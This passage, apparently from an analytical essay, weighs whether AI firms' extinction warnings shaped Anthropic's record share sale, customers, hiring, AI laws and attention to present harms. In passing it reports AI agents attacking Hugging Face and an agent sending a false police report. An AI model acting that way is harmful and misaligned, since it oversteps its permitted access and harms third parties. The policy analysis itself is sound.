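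Now suppose the warning also convinces the investor that success is 60% likely instead of 50%. With the 10% risk of extinction that doesn't depend on success, the AI share's expected value rises from $99 to $106.20. Serazio has this effect in mind. The calculation shows that the effect is possible and could outweigh the fear of dying. It doesn't show that any investor's estimate of success rose after a warning.

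### The share sale

Anthropic had planned to charge between $70 and $78 a share but sold at $83, raising $81.3 billion in the largest initial public offering ever. When trading began on 19 November, the shares opened at $111.50, 34% above the sale price, and closed at $97.17, 17% above it. Investors had ordered about six times as many shares as were available, according to The National's *Anthropic shares close 17% above IPO price after volatile Nasdaq debut* (2026). Anthropic (2026) announced the next day that the banks managing the sale had used an option to buy more shares, bringing the total to about $93.5 billion.

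So talk of extinction didn't put investors off, but it is much harder to say whether it attracted them. The first-day rise is weak evidence, because investors had known about the warnings for months before the shares were priced, so the $83 price already included any effect. The rise also brought Anthropic no more money for the shares it had sold. Ana Maria Constantin (2026) reports in *Anthropic shares jump 34% at open in record Nasdaq debut* that SpaceX's shares rose 19% on their first day. SpaceX had devoted far fewer pages to risk.

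Some buyers also had business reasons to invest. Seven companies, including Google, Microsoft and Nvidia, bought another $26 billion of shares privately at the same price. These seven sell chips or computing power, or make parts for companies that do. By the end of September Anthropic had committed to spending about $895 billion, nearly all of it on computing, so its suppliers had good reason to buy shares whatever they thought about superintelligence.

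### Why the sale can't settle the question

A company that sells shares to the public in the United States must disclose the important risks, and investors can sue if it leaves one out. Anthropic could hardly have omitted a danger that its chief executive had described in public essays, so the warning in its prospectus would look much the same whether the company hoped to impress investors or only to obey the law. The disclosure rules don't explain the essays themselves, or the interviews in which executives gave a numerical probability of disaster.

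Anthropic's growth is another explanation for the high price. Its revenue for the first nine months of 2026 was $33.2 billion, up from $2.5 billion in the same months of 2025, according to Andrew Moran. Investors had given the same reason before. When they valued the company at $183 billion in September 2025, Jonathan Weber and Madeline Renbarger wrote that "the basic numbers" explained their enthusiasm (*Frontier Model Competition Is Wide Open as Anthropic Closes the Gap*). Anthropic then expected its revenue to reach a rate of $9 billion a year by December.

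A rough comparison of these figures suggests that the warnings explain little of the rise in the company's value. In September 2025 the company was valued at about 20 times the yearly revenue it expected to reach. At $83 a share it was worth about $1.5 trillion, or 22 times its yearly revenue, estimated as four times its latest quarterly revenue. The warnings became much louder between the two valuations, but the price of each dollar of revenue hardly changed. This is only weak evidence, because only the first valuation is compared with forecast revenue, and investors usually pay less per dollar of revenue as a company grows. Amodei was also giving warnings before September 2025, so they could have raised both valuations.

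No company similar to Anthropic has kept silent about the danger, so there is nothing to compare it with. The heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and SpaceX have all given similar warnings. Meta's leaders didn't sign the 2023 extinction statement, but Meta earns its money from advertising, so its share price is weak evidence of how investors value an AI developer.

Professional estimates of Anthropic's value differed about tenfold. The data company PitchBook put it at $1.42 trillion, while the research firm New Constructs thought the company might be worth as little as $144 billion. If warnings of danger added or subtracted 5%, nobody could detect the effect among estimates that far apart. A better test would be an experiment in which researchers gave similar investors the same prospectus, with or without the passages on extinction, and asked what they would pay.

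### Customers

The economics writer Noah Smith thinks talk of danger repels buyers. In *AI has the worst sales pitch I've ever seen* (2026), he imagines a salesman offering a microwave that cooks perfectly, paralyses its owners so that they can never work again, and has a 2 to 25% chance of destroying the human race. Smith says he would call the FBI, and he considers the pitch only a slight exaggeration of what OpenAI and Anthropic tell the public.

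Smith finds the warnings about extinction less foolish than the promise to make people economically useless. He thinks the fears are sincere, and that the companies are really saying their own AI is less likely to kill people than a rival's. That could be a reasonable sales pitch, but an AI company can sell reliability without mentioning extinction, just as a carmaker can advertise good brakes without claiming that all cars are death traps.

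Anthropic courts businesses by stressing how careful it is, according to the Associated Press story. Axios' *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch* (2026) attributes the company's lead over OpenAI and xAI largely to its early focus on business customers. Neither report shows that those customers chose Claude because they feared extinction, or even because they thought it was safer. They may have preferred it for writing software.

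Advertisements show what companies expect to attract customers. Serazio studied more than seventy television commercials for AI and found themes of empowerment and efficiency. In the ones he describes, AI organises a book club or helps with a child's fan letter. If the companies believed that fear of extinction sold subscriptions, they would have an incentive to use it in their advertising.

Warnings about jobs differ from warnings about extinction because the people who decide to buy AI for a company are often not the people it might replace, whereas extinction would kill them too. In January 2026 Amodei warned that AI could eliminate half of entry-level office jobs within five years. Graduates hear this as a threat, but employers may expect to spend less on wages. So Smith can be right that the public hates this warning while Olson is also right that it interests the people with budgets.

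Customers seem to have cared more about the quality of the models than about warnings. Anthropic's revenue rose by about 144% from the first quarter of 2026 to the second, and by 47% from the second to the third. Growth slowed in the months of the Hugging Face attack and Coxon's resignation, when talk of danger was at its height. Mowshowitz attributes the slowdown mainly to disappointing models and a strong rival from OpenAI. Growth of 47% in three months is still very fast, so the figures don't show that the warnings drove customers away either.

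Anthropic did lose one large group of customers by acting on a safety concern. It refused to let the Defense Department use Claude without limits for autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans. edgyoptimist's *AI, at a Crossroads* says the government then labelled the company a "supply chain risk" and banned Pentagon contractors from using Claude. But the government was punishing Anthropic for its refusal, and a company that only warned of extinction might have kept those customers.

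### Recruits

Anthropic has fewer than 6,000 employees and, by Mowshowitz's calculation, earned over $6.6 million per employee in the past year. Even a small advantage in hiring could therefore be worth a great deal. Amodei says that recruits have chosen Anthropic for its responsible practices, which suggests that it has such an advantage, but this account comes from the company's own head. Employees also receive shares that have made many of them rich, so it is hard to know how many would have come for the safety work alone.

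A company that recruits people by telling them the technology may be deadly also hires people who will object when they think the company isn't being careful. When Coxon resigned, he accused both Anthropic and OpenAI of "gambling with our lives". The day before trading began, a group of scientists signed a statement that Anthropic was "not a safe AI company". Such accusations do more damage to a company that has made safety part of its reputation than to one that never mentioned safety.

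On the first day of trading, Amodei said that Anthropic would take as long as necessary to make sure its systems were safe. *Anthropic's IPO caps an explosive growth period for the AI startup* (Huamani, 2026) notes that the company now also faces pressure from shareholders to make profits. Keeping Amodei's promise may mean delaying a product that investors are counting on. Investors who paid $83 a share either thought the delays would be short or didn't expect them to happen. They had some reason for this, because on Mowshowitz's reading of the prospectus, Anthropic would slow down only if the rest of the industry did too.

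### Lawsuits and insurance

Opponents can use a company's warnings against it in court. On 12 November, a week before trading began, four non-profit groups asked a California court to block Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX's AI business from developing their models. They allege that the companies knew they couldn't reliably control the technology. CBS News' *Anthropic, OpenAI and other AI developers can't control their own tech* reports that the groups cite Altman's 2015 remark that AI would probably end the world and Amodei's 2025 estimate of a 25% chance of disaster as evidence.

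The groups cite incidents as well as quotations. Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026) opens with the July attack on Hugging Face, then describes others, including one in which an AI agent sent a false report to the Philadelphia police. No court has yet tested these allegations. But a company that has spent years describing a danger will find it hard to argue that nobody could have foreseen it. The groups are asking for an order to stop rather than for money, and a successful order could cost a business whose value depends on better models more than any fine.

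Investors don't appear to have been very worried, since six days later they paid more than Anthropic had planned to charge. Insurers may be harder to reassure. Anthropic told investors that no single insurer, and possibly not even the whole insurance industry, could cover the harm from a catastrophic AI accident. Shareholders would have to bear any uninsured losses.

Keeping quiet also carries legal risks. A reader of Newport's post compared AI developers with the fossil fuel companies of the 1970s, which knew that their products could do grave harm and worked hard to hide it. American states and cities have since sued oil companies for hiding it. A developer that expects its product to be dangerous can end up in court either for saying so or for concealing it, and once it decides to sell shares to the public, it is legally required to disclose the danger.

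## Whether talk of danger wins AI companies favourable regulation

Critics who think AI companies use talk of danger to influence the law make two accusations. One is that warnings lead to rules that only large companies can afford to follow, which keeps small competitors out. The other is that warnings about distant disasters delay rules on the products companies already sell. These accusations imply opposite aims, because keeping competitors out this way requires new laws, while delay requires lawmakers to do as little as possible.

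### Bootleggers and Baptists

In 1983 the economist Bruce Yandle pointed out that Baptists supported laws against selling alcohol on Sundays for moral reasons, while bootleggers benefited because they sold more when the shops were shut. Marc Andreessen, whose venture capital firm a16z invests in AI start-ups and in OpenAI, applied the idea to AI in 2023, using Prohibition as his example (Fortune, 2023). Andreessen (2023) casts people who sincerely fear AI as the Baptists and the heads of AI companies as the bootleggers, who would make more money if the government approved a few large suppliers and kept out start-ups and free software. His firm has since made the same argument about the donors who fund AI safety groups.

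Sam Altman had given Andreessen some evidence. In June, Fortune (2023) reported that Altman said he opposed regulatory capture, in which regulated firms shape the rules to their own advantage, but also recommended licences for AI systems above a certain capability. A licence requirement is about the most effective barrier to new competitors that a government can create.

In October 2025 David Sacks, then President Trump's adviser on AI, accused Anthropic of "running a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering" and blamed it for a "state regulatory frenzy" that hurt start-ups (Pietsch 2025, *Anthropic Is Running a Strategy Based on Fear-Mongering*). Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, called the attack "perplexing" and said the company agreed with the administration in many areas (The Decoder, *Trump's AI advisor accuses Anthropic of "regulatory capture"*).

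The economics behind the barrier charge is sound. Suppose a law costs every developer $5 million a year in lawyers, tests and reports. That is 10% of revenue for a start-up with sales of $50 million, but only 0.05% for a company with sales of $10 billion. Despite its own costs, the large company may gain from the law if the start-up gives up. But if the law exempts every company with revenue below $500 million, the start-up pays nothing, and no company pays more than 1% of its revenue. So if the barrier charge is right, we would expect companies that warn of danger to support binding rules and resist exemptions for small firms.

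### The tobacco comparison

The delay charge appears in *How “existential risk” became the AI industry’s most successful strategy* (Kayser-Bril, 2026), published in April 2026 by AlgorithmWatch, a European group that studies automated decisions. The article begins with a meeting at the Plaza Hotel in New York in December 1953, where heads of American cigarette companies decided to answer the evidence against smoking by calling for more research. Other industries copied them. Kayser-Bril thinks AI companies have found a new method, which is to point to a possible future catastrophe that makes discrimination or deepfakes look minor.

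His main example is the European Union's AI Act. In 2021 the European Commission's documents on AI risks didn't mention the collapse of society. In September 2023 the Commission's president, Ursula von der Leyen, repeated the extinction statement that Altman and Amodei had signed that May, then praised the voluntary rules that American companies had drawn up. Kayser-Bril says that a few months later she pushed to weaken much of the act.

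The order of events doesn't support him as well as he suggests. When the act became law in 2024, most of its rules covered existing uses of AI, such as software that screens job applicants. It also included duties for the most capable general models, which the Commission's 2021 draft had lacked. The Commission's main proposal to weaken the act came in November 2025, more than two years after the speech, and its stated aim was to help European companies compete. When OpenAI lobbied EU officials in 2022, it used the old method of playing a danger down, arguing that its GPT-3 model was not in itself a high-risk system.

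Historians can document the tobacco companies' plan because lawsuits forced the companies to release their internal papers. Kayser-Bril cites no such document for AI, and thinks it more likely that executives noticed the power of the story than that they met to plan it. His theory can still be checked against the record. It predicts that companies that warn of extinction will offer promises in place of laws, and will oppose or weaken rules on what they already sell.

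Ordinary self-interest makes a simpler prediction, which is that companies will oppose expensive rules whatever they say about danger.

### SB 1047

The first big test was SB 1047, a bill introduced in 2024 by California state senator Scott Wiener. It would have required developers to test their models for the ability to cause mass casualties or at least $500 million of damage, keep a way to shut them down, and hire outside auditors. The bill applied to models that took more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations and over $100 million to train, which few companies could afford.

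OpenAI opposed California's SB 1047, arguing that the federal government should make such rules and that a state law would drive companies out of California. This fits poorly with the charge that AI companies want regulation in order to keep out competitors. The bill was less strict than the licensing Altman had recommended a year earlier, since developers would not have needed permission to release a model. Google, Meta and Andreessen's firm also opposed it. Elon Musk supported it, although it would have covered his own company, xAI.

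Anthropic first asked for changes to the bill, arguing that the state shouldn't fix safety practices in law when nobody yet knew which were best. Wiener then dropped a planned state agency and gave up much of the state's power to penalise a developer before any harm had occurred. Anthropic wrote that the amended bill's benefits probably outweighed its drawbacks, but did not endorse it. Since a penalty that comes after the harm is useless if the harm is extinction, Anthropic had helped to weaken the part of the bill that mattered most for the gravest danger it warned of.

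Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047 in September 2024. One of his reasons was that the bill covered only the largest models, and so spared small developers, when smaller models might be just as dangerous.

Start-ups could still have suffered indirectly. Many build on models that Meta and others release for free, and opponents feared that Meta would stop releasing its models if it might be liable for what other people did with them. A size threshold doesn't fully address that worry.

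### The laws that passed

A year later Newsom signed SB 53, also by Wiener. It requires large developers to publish how they deal with catastrophic risks and to report serious incidents, and it protects employees who raise concerns. The maximum fine is $1 million per violation, which Anthropic earned about every twelve minutes in the first nine months of 2026.

Anthropic endorsed SB 53 shortly before it passed. That October, Amodei rebutted Sacks's accusation, with support from the investor Reid Hoffman (Nolan (2025), in *Reid Hoffman rallies behind Anthropic in clash with Trump administration*). Amodei pointed out that the law exempts companies with revenue below $500 million, and said that Anthropic had proposed an early version of that exemption. Readers can confirm the exemption in the law without trusting his account of motives, and a company that wanted to burden start-ups would have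 opposed it.

OpenAI initially opposed SB 53. In August 2026, the month after its agents attacked Hugging Face, it asked California for a tougher version (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*). It wanted the state to "expand safeguards" (Chen, 2026, *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws*).

New York's RAISE Act began as a stricter bill. In June 2025 Clark complained that its fines could hurt smaller companies. This is evidence against the charge that AI companies want regulation as a barrier to smaller competitors, but the argument was also convenient for Anthropic, because the bill would have applied to it. After technology companies lobbied Governor Kathy Hochul, she agreed to sign the bill if it was amended to be close to SB 53, with the maximum fine for a first violation cut from $10 million to $1 million. Both Anthropic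 and OpenAI then expressed support. OpenAI now lists the RAISE Act, SB 53 and Illinois's SB 315 among the state laws and bills it supports, and says all three emphasise transparency and public reporting about catastrophic risks. The developers of the most advanced models bear the cost of these reports.

Two Californian laws of September 2026 deal with AI auditors. Under SB 813 a state agency will set criteria for approving independent organisations that assess AI risks, but the law itself doesn't require any developer to hire one (Diario TI, *OpenAI pide reglas federales obligatorias para la seguridad de la IA avanzada*, 2026). AB 1405 creates a register of AI auditors, with rules on independence and record-keeping. From 2029 only registered auditors may carry out the audits the law covers.

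| Law | Outcome | Size threshold for developers | Who bears the cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 1047 (California, 2024) | Governor vetoed it | More than 10²⁶ operations and $100 million to train a model | Developers above the threshold; perhaps start-ups that use their free models |
| SB 53 (California, 2025) | In force | More than 10²⁶ operations; main duties only above $500 million in yearly revenue | Mostly large developers |
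| RAISE Act (New York, 2025) | Takes effect in January 2027 | $500 million in yearly revenue, after the amendments | Large developers |
| SB 813 (California, 2026) | Governor signed it | None, because audits are voluntary | The state, and developers that choose an audit |
| AB 1405 (California, 2026) | Governor signed it | None, because the law regulates auditors | Auditors, and the companies that hire them |

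A start-up that trains a model above the computing threshold has probably spent tens of millions of dollars on computing alone, so the cost of writing reports is unlikely to stop it. Voluntary audits could become a barrier later if big customers refuse to buy from unaudited developers. Unlike the ban proposed by Sanders and Casar, none of these laws would stop anyone from building superintelligence.

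Companies can also influence a law after it passes, when officials decide what a report must contain or who counts as independent. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026) argues that how California carries out SB 53 will affect the rest of the United States and other countries. Outsiders would find regulatory capture at that stage much harder to see than a public letter against a bill.

### The election money

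In the congressional elections of November 2026, two networks of super PACs, political committees that can raise and spend unlimited sums, fought over how to regulate AI. Leading the Future wanted light regulation and a single set of national rules that would override state laws (pre-emption). Public First wanted stricter rules and opposed pre-emption.

Andreessen, his partner Ben Horowitz and their firm gave Leading the Future $50 million, and OpenAI's president Greg Brockman and his wife gave $25 million, according to Reuters' *OpenAI president seeks AI safeguards as group he funds opposes curbs* (2026). On the other side, Anthropic provided half of the $80 million that Public First Action had raised (Scripps News, *AI interest groups pour tens of millions of dollars into 2026 election*). Anthropic stipulated that its gift could not be used for elections (Sledge, 2026, *AI Tried to Buy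 the Midterms*), but such a gift can free other donors' money for campaigning. Amodei personally gave the network $1 million.

Public First said it spent more than $63 million on the election, and Leading the Future spent at least $54 million (NDTV Profit, *AI Safety Advocates Make Gains After $110 Million Midterm Fight*). A tracker that covers only House and Senate races puts spending by all AI super PACs at $79 million (Stan, 2026, *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina*).

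The most expensive fight was that June's Democratic congressional primary in New York, where Alex Bores, who co-wrote the RAISE Act, was running. Leading the Future spent more than $8.1 million against him, and Public First spent about $15 million for him. Bores lost, but the winner, Micah Lasher, had also campaigned on AI safety.

Results elsewhere are weak evidence of what the spending achieved. Forty-one of the 48 candidates Leading the Future backed won, but many were in safe seats. Ten of Public First's 17 won, including Wiener. Candidates didn't always agree with their backers, either. Leading the Future spent over $2 million on Byron Donalds, now Florida's governor-elect, who then came out in favour of state AI rules that its funders opposed. Still, a group that wants to prevent regulation has the easier task, because a federal bill must pass both chambers and escape a veto, and its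 opponents need to block it at only one of those stages.

Most of the known money spent opposing strict rules came from people who play down the danger, such as Andreessen. His firm owns part of OpenAI, so it would share in the profits if warnings of danger led to rules that shielded OpenAI from competition. But the firm spent money to prevent strict rules, perhaps because it has more at stake in start-ups.

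Brockman is harder to classify. OpenAI says he and his wife gave the money in a personal capacity, but Leading the Future opposes rules that "unduly constrain or delay AI development", and it was attacking a co-author of a law that OpenAI says it supports. OpenAI employees objected strongly, and at the end of September Brockman told them he had no plans to give a second $25 million, because the group had become "so much of a distraction" (Stan (2026), in *Greg Brockman backs out of a second $25m donation*).

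Anthropic's opposition to pre-emption fits Sacks's accusation better than anything else in its record. If twenty states each pass a slightly different law, every company they cover has to understand all twenty, which is easier for companies with large legal departments. But this hurts start-ups only if the laws apply to them, and SB 53 and the RAISE Act mostly don't.

### OpenAI's call for mandatory rules

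Axios (2025) observed that by March 2025 the leading AI companies had moved from asking for regulation and warning of dangers to talking about growth and beating China. Trump had just returned to office, and his administration cared most about competitiveness. If warnings had been the companies' main way of shaping the law, they gave it up when the administration changed.

OpenAI again called for regulation after the Hugging Face attack. On 9 September 2026, its head of global affairs called for mandatory national safety requirements and said that OpenAI would support state laws until Congress acted (Lehane, 2026, *The AI policy window is open. We need to act*). OpenAI wanted common tests, independent assessments, stronger cybersecurity and mandatory reporting of serious incidents. NDTV's *In Shift, OpenAI Calls For US Regulations On Most Powerful AI Models* describes this as a reversal,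 since OpenAI had resisted regulation and opposed separate state laws. Critics close to the White House repeated the charge that the companies were seeking rules to protect their dominance and raise costs for smaller competitors.

The proposal itself doesn't fit that criticism. OpenAI asked that the rules apply only to the handful of companies that build the most powerful models, and that Congress not use them to restrict models that developers release publicly. But it tied the duties to a model's abilities rather than the company's size, so they would also apply to a small firm that caught up. Whether they would be a barrier to such a firm would depend on where Congress set the threshold and how much the tests cost.

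OpenAI also backed four Californian bills that day, including SB 813 and AB 1405. It admitted that it had not endorsed some of them before, and NDTV reports that it had lobbied against some. The legislature had already passed all four, and Newsom signed SB 813 and AB 1405 the same day (The Business Times' *OpenAI pushes for mandatory national AI safety rules*), so the endorsement can have done little to help those two. A third bill, SB 1119, requires risk assessments and child-safety audits for companion chatbots. Although OpenAI's support came late, backing a rule on existing products is the opposite of what the delay charge predicts.

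### The White House accord

On 29 September 2026, representatives of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed an AI safety accord with Trump. According to Reuters, they agreed to work with "independent auditors" and to ensure that their AI tools don't "hack or access technical systems in unintended ways". No court can enforce the accord. After meeting the executives, Trump said that the industry should have no government guardrails and could police itself because "they love our country" (Common Dreams' *'Stand With the People'*). The advocacy group Public Citizen calculated that executives at the meeting had given more than $220 million to Trump's super PAC and other projects connected with him.

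This is close to the pattern Kayser-Bril described in Europe, where voluntary promises followed alarm about powerful AI. The accord is good evidence for the charge of delay only if it replaced a law that was otherwise likely to pass, and it may not have, because Trump had already rejected binding rules. A company can also prefer a promise to a law without predicting catastrophe. Meta's leaders signed the accord too, though they had not signed the 2023 extinction statement.

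### Which charge fits which company

The evidence supports a much weaker accusation against Anthropic than the one Sacks made. There is little sign that Anthropic used fear to shut out start-ups, but it did support rules that cost it little and were somewhat useful against competitors of its own size. SB 53 required little new of Anthropic, which had had a published safety policy since 2023, and the law made it harder for large rivals to save money by dropping similar policies. This is an ordinary commercial advantage and doesn't make the rules bad.

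OpenAI looked like a bootlegger in 2023, when Altman asked for licences. But it then opposed both SB 1047 and SB 53, which would have bound it and a few rivals while sparing almost everyone else. Its record until August 2026 better fits a modified version of the delay charge. OpenAI could say that it favoured regulation, and could cite its preference for a national law, which Congress showed no sign of passing, as a reason to oppose the state laws on offer. Those laws dealt with the catastrophes Altman had warned about, so OpenAI was resisting rules on distant danger too, rather than using talk of it to escape rules on present harms, as Kayser-Bril alleges.

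Google and Meta opposed SB 1047 alongside OpenAI. Meta's leaders had said far less about extinction, so ordinary self-interest explains its position without relying on either charge. Musk's support for the bill went against xAI's immediate interests, unless he expected it to slow his rivals more than xAI.

OpenAI's conversion is too recent to judge, and so far the company has sacrificed little for it. Democrats will have 56 seats in the new Senate and at least 250 in the House, but overriding Trump's veto would take 67 and 290 (Wiblin, *A plan for how the new Congress saves us from AI disaster*). A strong law is currently so unlikely to pass that a company can ask for one at almost no risk. A better test will be what OpenAI and Anthropic say about a particular bill that is a few votes short of passing and has penalties large enough to hurt them.

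## Whether talk of extinction draws attention from present harms

Talk of extinction could hurt people even if it never helped a company get a favourable law. Newspapers have limited space, legislatures limited time and charitable foundations limited money. If superintelligence takes up more of each, less may be left for people such as a man whom police arrest because face recognition software misidentified him. Most people who make this criticism were studying the harms of AI before ChatGPT existed.

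### The charge

The computer scientist Timnit Gebru left Google in 2020 after a dispute over a paper on the dangers of large language models, which she had written with the linguist Emily Bender and others. In March 2023, the Future of Life Institute called for a six-month pause in training the most powerful models. Gebru, Bender and their co-authors replied in a statement published by the Distributed AI Research Institute (DAIR, 2023), which Gebru had founded after leaving Google. They thought it "dangerous to distract ourselves with a fantasized AI-enabled utopia or apocalypse". After the extinction statement that May, Bender accused "AI bros" of screaming "Look a monster!" to distract everyone from their own practices (Goudarzi, 2023).

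Bender and Alex Hanna of DAIR list present harms in Scientific American's *AI Causes Real Harm. Let’s Focus on That over the End-of-Humanity Hype*, including wrongful arrests, deepfake pornography, discrimination in housing and health care, and software that cheats workers of their wages. Companies train models on the work of artists and writers without paying them, and pay other people low wages to label disturbing material so that chatbots won't repeat it. DAIR's *The Real Harms of AI Systems* adds automated weapons and surveillance, which refugees and other vulnerable people often face first.

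Ryan Calo, a law professor, explained in Undark in 2023 how talk of extinction could make these harms worse. He wrote that people could in theory attend to everything, but in practice "money and attention are finite", and the extinction statement itself had used the word "priority". He also thought that acting on the risk of extinction would cost companies little more than vague white papers, workshops and donations, whereas reducing bias or energy use would cost them a lot. That was a fair guess in 2023, but by September 2026 Sanders and Casar were proposing to ban superintelligence and imprison offenders, which would cost a frontier developer far more than an audit for bias.

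That same month, Lennard (2026) argued in *Tech CEOs' Doomsaying Is a Distraction from Real, Existing Harms of AI* that it hardly matters whether Altman, Amodei and Musk believe their warnings, because the warnings are convenient either way. She found it suspicious that the warnings came just as opposition to data centres and to AI in classrooms was growing. But that opposition had grown during a summer full of alarming news about AI agents, which we would not expect if such news made people forget about data centres.

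Gebru and the philosopher Émile Torres trace the problem to a set of ideologies they call TESCREAL, an acronym for seven movements that include transhumanism, effective altruism and longtermism. DAIR's *The TESCREAL Bundle* presents their argument that the ambition to build human-level AI has its roots in eugenics. Whether or not that history is accurate, longtermism can lead people to neglect present harms. Someone who counts 10⁵² future lives, as Bostrom did, will give wage theft almost no weight by comparison and conclude that it is correct to move attention away from it.

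However, people can fear extinction without counting future lives if they think it likely enough. Bender and Hanna also reject the claim that it is likely, and call the evidence for such disasters thin or even nonexistent. If they are right, any attention that extinction gets is wasted. If the risk is anywhere near 10%, giving it some of the attention that now goes to other harms could be reasonable. Anyone who calls extinction a distraction is therefore assuming an answer to how likely it is. Whether talk of extinction draws any attention from other harms is a separate, testable question.

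### The experiments

Hoes and Gilardi, two political scientists at the University of Zurich, ran the main test. *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (2025) reports their three online experiments with 10,800 people in all. They recruited 3,000 Americans in February 2024, 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons that May, and another 4,800 Americans in June.

Participants in the main groups each read five headlines with a few lines of text. One group's headlines presented AI as a threat to humanity's existence, another's covered immediate harms, and a third's covered benefits. A control group read nothing. Hoes and Gilardi had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in the style of the New York Times, so that the headlines would differ between groups only in content. Participants then rated how capable AI was of causing various harms, how likely the harms were within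 ten years, and how much they would matter if they happened.

The table shows how the headlines about existential risk changed the ratings, compared with the control group. An asterisk marks a change that is not statistically significant at the 5% level after correction for the number of comparisons.

| Rating | February 2024 | May 2024 | June 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause existential harm (1 to 5) | +0.28 | not measured | +0.25 |
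| AI's capability to cause immediate harm (1 to 5) | +0.18 | not measured | +0.12* |
| Likelihood of immediate harm (1 to 10) | not measured | +0.36* | +0.07* |
| Impact of immediate harm (1 to 10) | not measured | −0.42* | +0.11* |

The headlines made people rate AI as more capable of causing a catastrophe, by about a quarter of a point on a five-point scale. Only one figure in the lower three rows is negative, whereas most would be if the headlines had also distracted people from present harms.

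That figure, −0.42, narrowly misses the threshold. The correction matters because Hoes and Gilardi had registered 69 hypotheses in advance, and at a 5% threshold three or four would look significant by chance even if all were false. The larger June experiment found a slight rise instead, with a margin of error from roughly −0.2 to +0.4, calculated from the published figures. So the headlines may have made immediate harms seem a little less serious, but a large effect is unlikely. In every group, people thought AI more likely to cause immediate harms than existential ones.

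*Worries About AI Are Usually Complements Not Substitutes* concludes from this study that the distraction claim "simply is not true". That goes too far, because a participant can give both kinds of harm a 10, but a committee that spends a morning on superintelligence can't spend it on wage theft. Participants in the first two experiments also ranked the harms, which forces a choice, but the effects that Hoes and Gilardi report in their article come from the ratings. Five headlines are also much less exposure than months of news.

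The public also doesn't set the agendas of legislators, editors or foundations. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) accepts the experiments as evidence against a simple theory about individuals, but considers the question open for institutions. In a summary quoted by the University of Zurich, Hoes says cautiously that discussion of long-term risks does not "automatically" reduce alertness to present problems.

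### Newspapers

Suppose a newspaper publishes 100 articles about AI in a month: 10 on extinction, 60 on present harms and 30 on new products. Then a researcher resigns with a frightening warning, and the next month the newspaper publishes 30 articles on extinction.

A newspaper that publishes 100 articles on AI, 60 of them on present harms, could make room for extinction in several ways. If it still publishes 100 articles and cuts those on present harms to 40, extinction has displaced some of them. If it publishes 120 and keeps all 60, coverage of present harms hasn't shrunk. If it publishes 80 on present harms because fear of extinction has made its editors take AI more seriously, talk of extinction has increased that coverage. A researcher who looked only at shares would mistake the second case for displacement, because present harms would fall from 60% of the coverage to 50% without losing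 an article. Articles on extinction could also replace those on new products, which would leave coverage of present harms unchanged.

Counting articles is not enough either, because coverage of AI has grown for many reasons. The 80 articles on present harms might have been 100 without the scare. A good study would compare newspapers that covered a warning heavily with similar ones that didn't, before and after the warning appeared.

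Older British data suggest that news about products took up much of the space given to AI. A 2018 Reuters Institute study, cited in New Lines Magazine's *AI Hype and Panic Are Two Sides of the Same Coin*, found that more than half of British articles on AI focused on the industry's new products and that 12% mentioned Musk. Companies were shaping much of the coverage years before their leaders signed the extinction statement.

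*Big bang, low bar* discusses a June 2023 editorial in Nature which said that people should stop talking about "tomorrow's AI doomsday". Google searches for "AI ethics" and "algorithmic bias" were higher after that spring's warnings than in the months before, but interest in AI as a whole was rising too. After allowing for that rise, the correlations with searches about extinction were weak and mixed. When those searches were high, searches for copyright tended to be somewhat lower, while searches for the Algorithmic Justice League, which campaigns against biased AI, tended to be higher.

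Present harms can also get less attention because of whom journalists choose to believe. Prospect's *We're all going to die, but not from AI* complains that in September 2026 journalists accepted the warnings of Coxon and Hubinger with little scrutiny, and either ignored critics or put them in a "sceptics box". Counting articles by subject would miss this, so researchers would have to count how often each person is quoted, and on what subject.

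### Foundations and legislatures

Grants to some of the best-known critics rose after the 2023 warnings. In 2021, the Ford Foundation gave the Algorithmic Justice League $570,000 over five years. In August 2023, three months after the extinction statement, it gave the group $1.33 million over three years, almost four times as much per year. Ford's yearly support for DAIR rose from about $330,000 to $550,000. In November 2023, ten American foundations promised more than $200 million for work on AI's current harms.

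Foundations take months to arrange a grant, so the warnings may have come too late to affect these figures, which don't cover the period since 2023. But the figures do make an immediate collapse in funding implausible. Much of the money for work on extinction has come from other donors, such as Open Philanthropy, that might otherwise have spent it on fighting pandemics or malaria. If so, the work on extinction drew money from those causes rather than from campaigns against biased software.

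Britain's AI Safety Summit of November 2023 is better evidence that talk of extinction draws attention from present harms. Three of its four round tables on risk dealt with subjects related to extinction, and the other covered democracy, human rights and fairness. The government said that existing international bodies were better placed to handle other problems. *Talking existential risk into being* (Westerstrand, Westerstrand and Koskinen, 2024) reports that 122 organisations signed an open letter to the prime minister, Rishi Sunak, objecting to the dominance of the industry's voices and the neglect of issues that affected the people they represented. But a House of Lords committee later called the apocalyptic fears exaggerated and said that they must not distract policymakers, according to *How could the United Nations Global Digital Compact prevent cultural imposition*.

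In laws and government orders, concern about extinction has mostly coexisted with concern about present harms. President Biden's executive order of October 2023 covered discrimination, fraud, privacy and job losses as well as risks from the most powerful models. Trump's revocation of the order in January 2025 was a setback for people worried about either kind of harm. The European Union's AI Act and the Californian bills of 2026 also cover both kinds.

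A list of laws omits any that legislators never had time to write, and it shows little about the quality of those they passed. Gebru thinks politicians now legislate from press releases without consulting independent experts. MDZ's *Por qué el discurso apocalíptico de la IA* summarises her view that the time between a company's announcement and a bill from Sanders keeps getting shorter, and that the bills are badly written as a result.

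Researchers could fairly easily make a better record of legislators' attention. *Worldwide AI ethics* sorts 200 AI guidelines by whether they deal with short-term problems, long-term ones or both. Researchers could sort bills, committee hearings and regulators' budgets the same way for every year since 2020. If attention to superintelligence commonly crowds out present harms, legislatures that held many hearings on it should have done less about discrimination and surveillance than similar legislatures that held few.

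### Whether the warnings make people feel powerless

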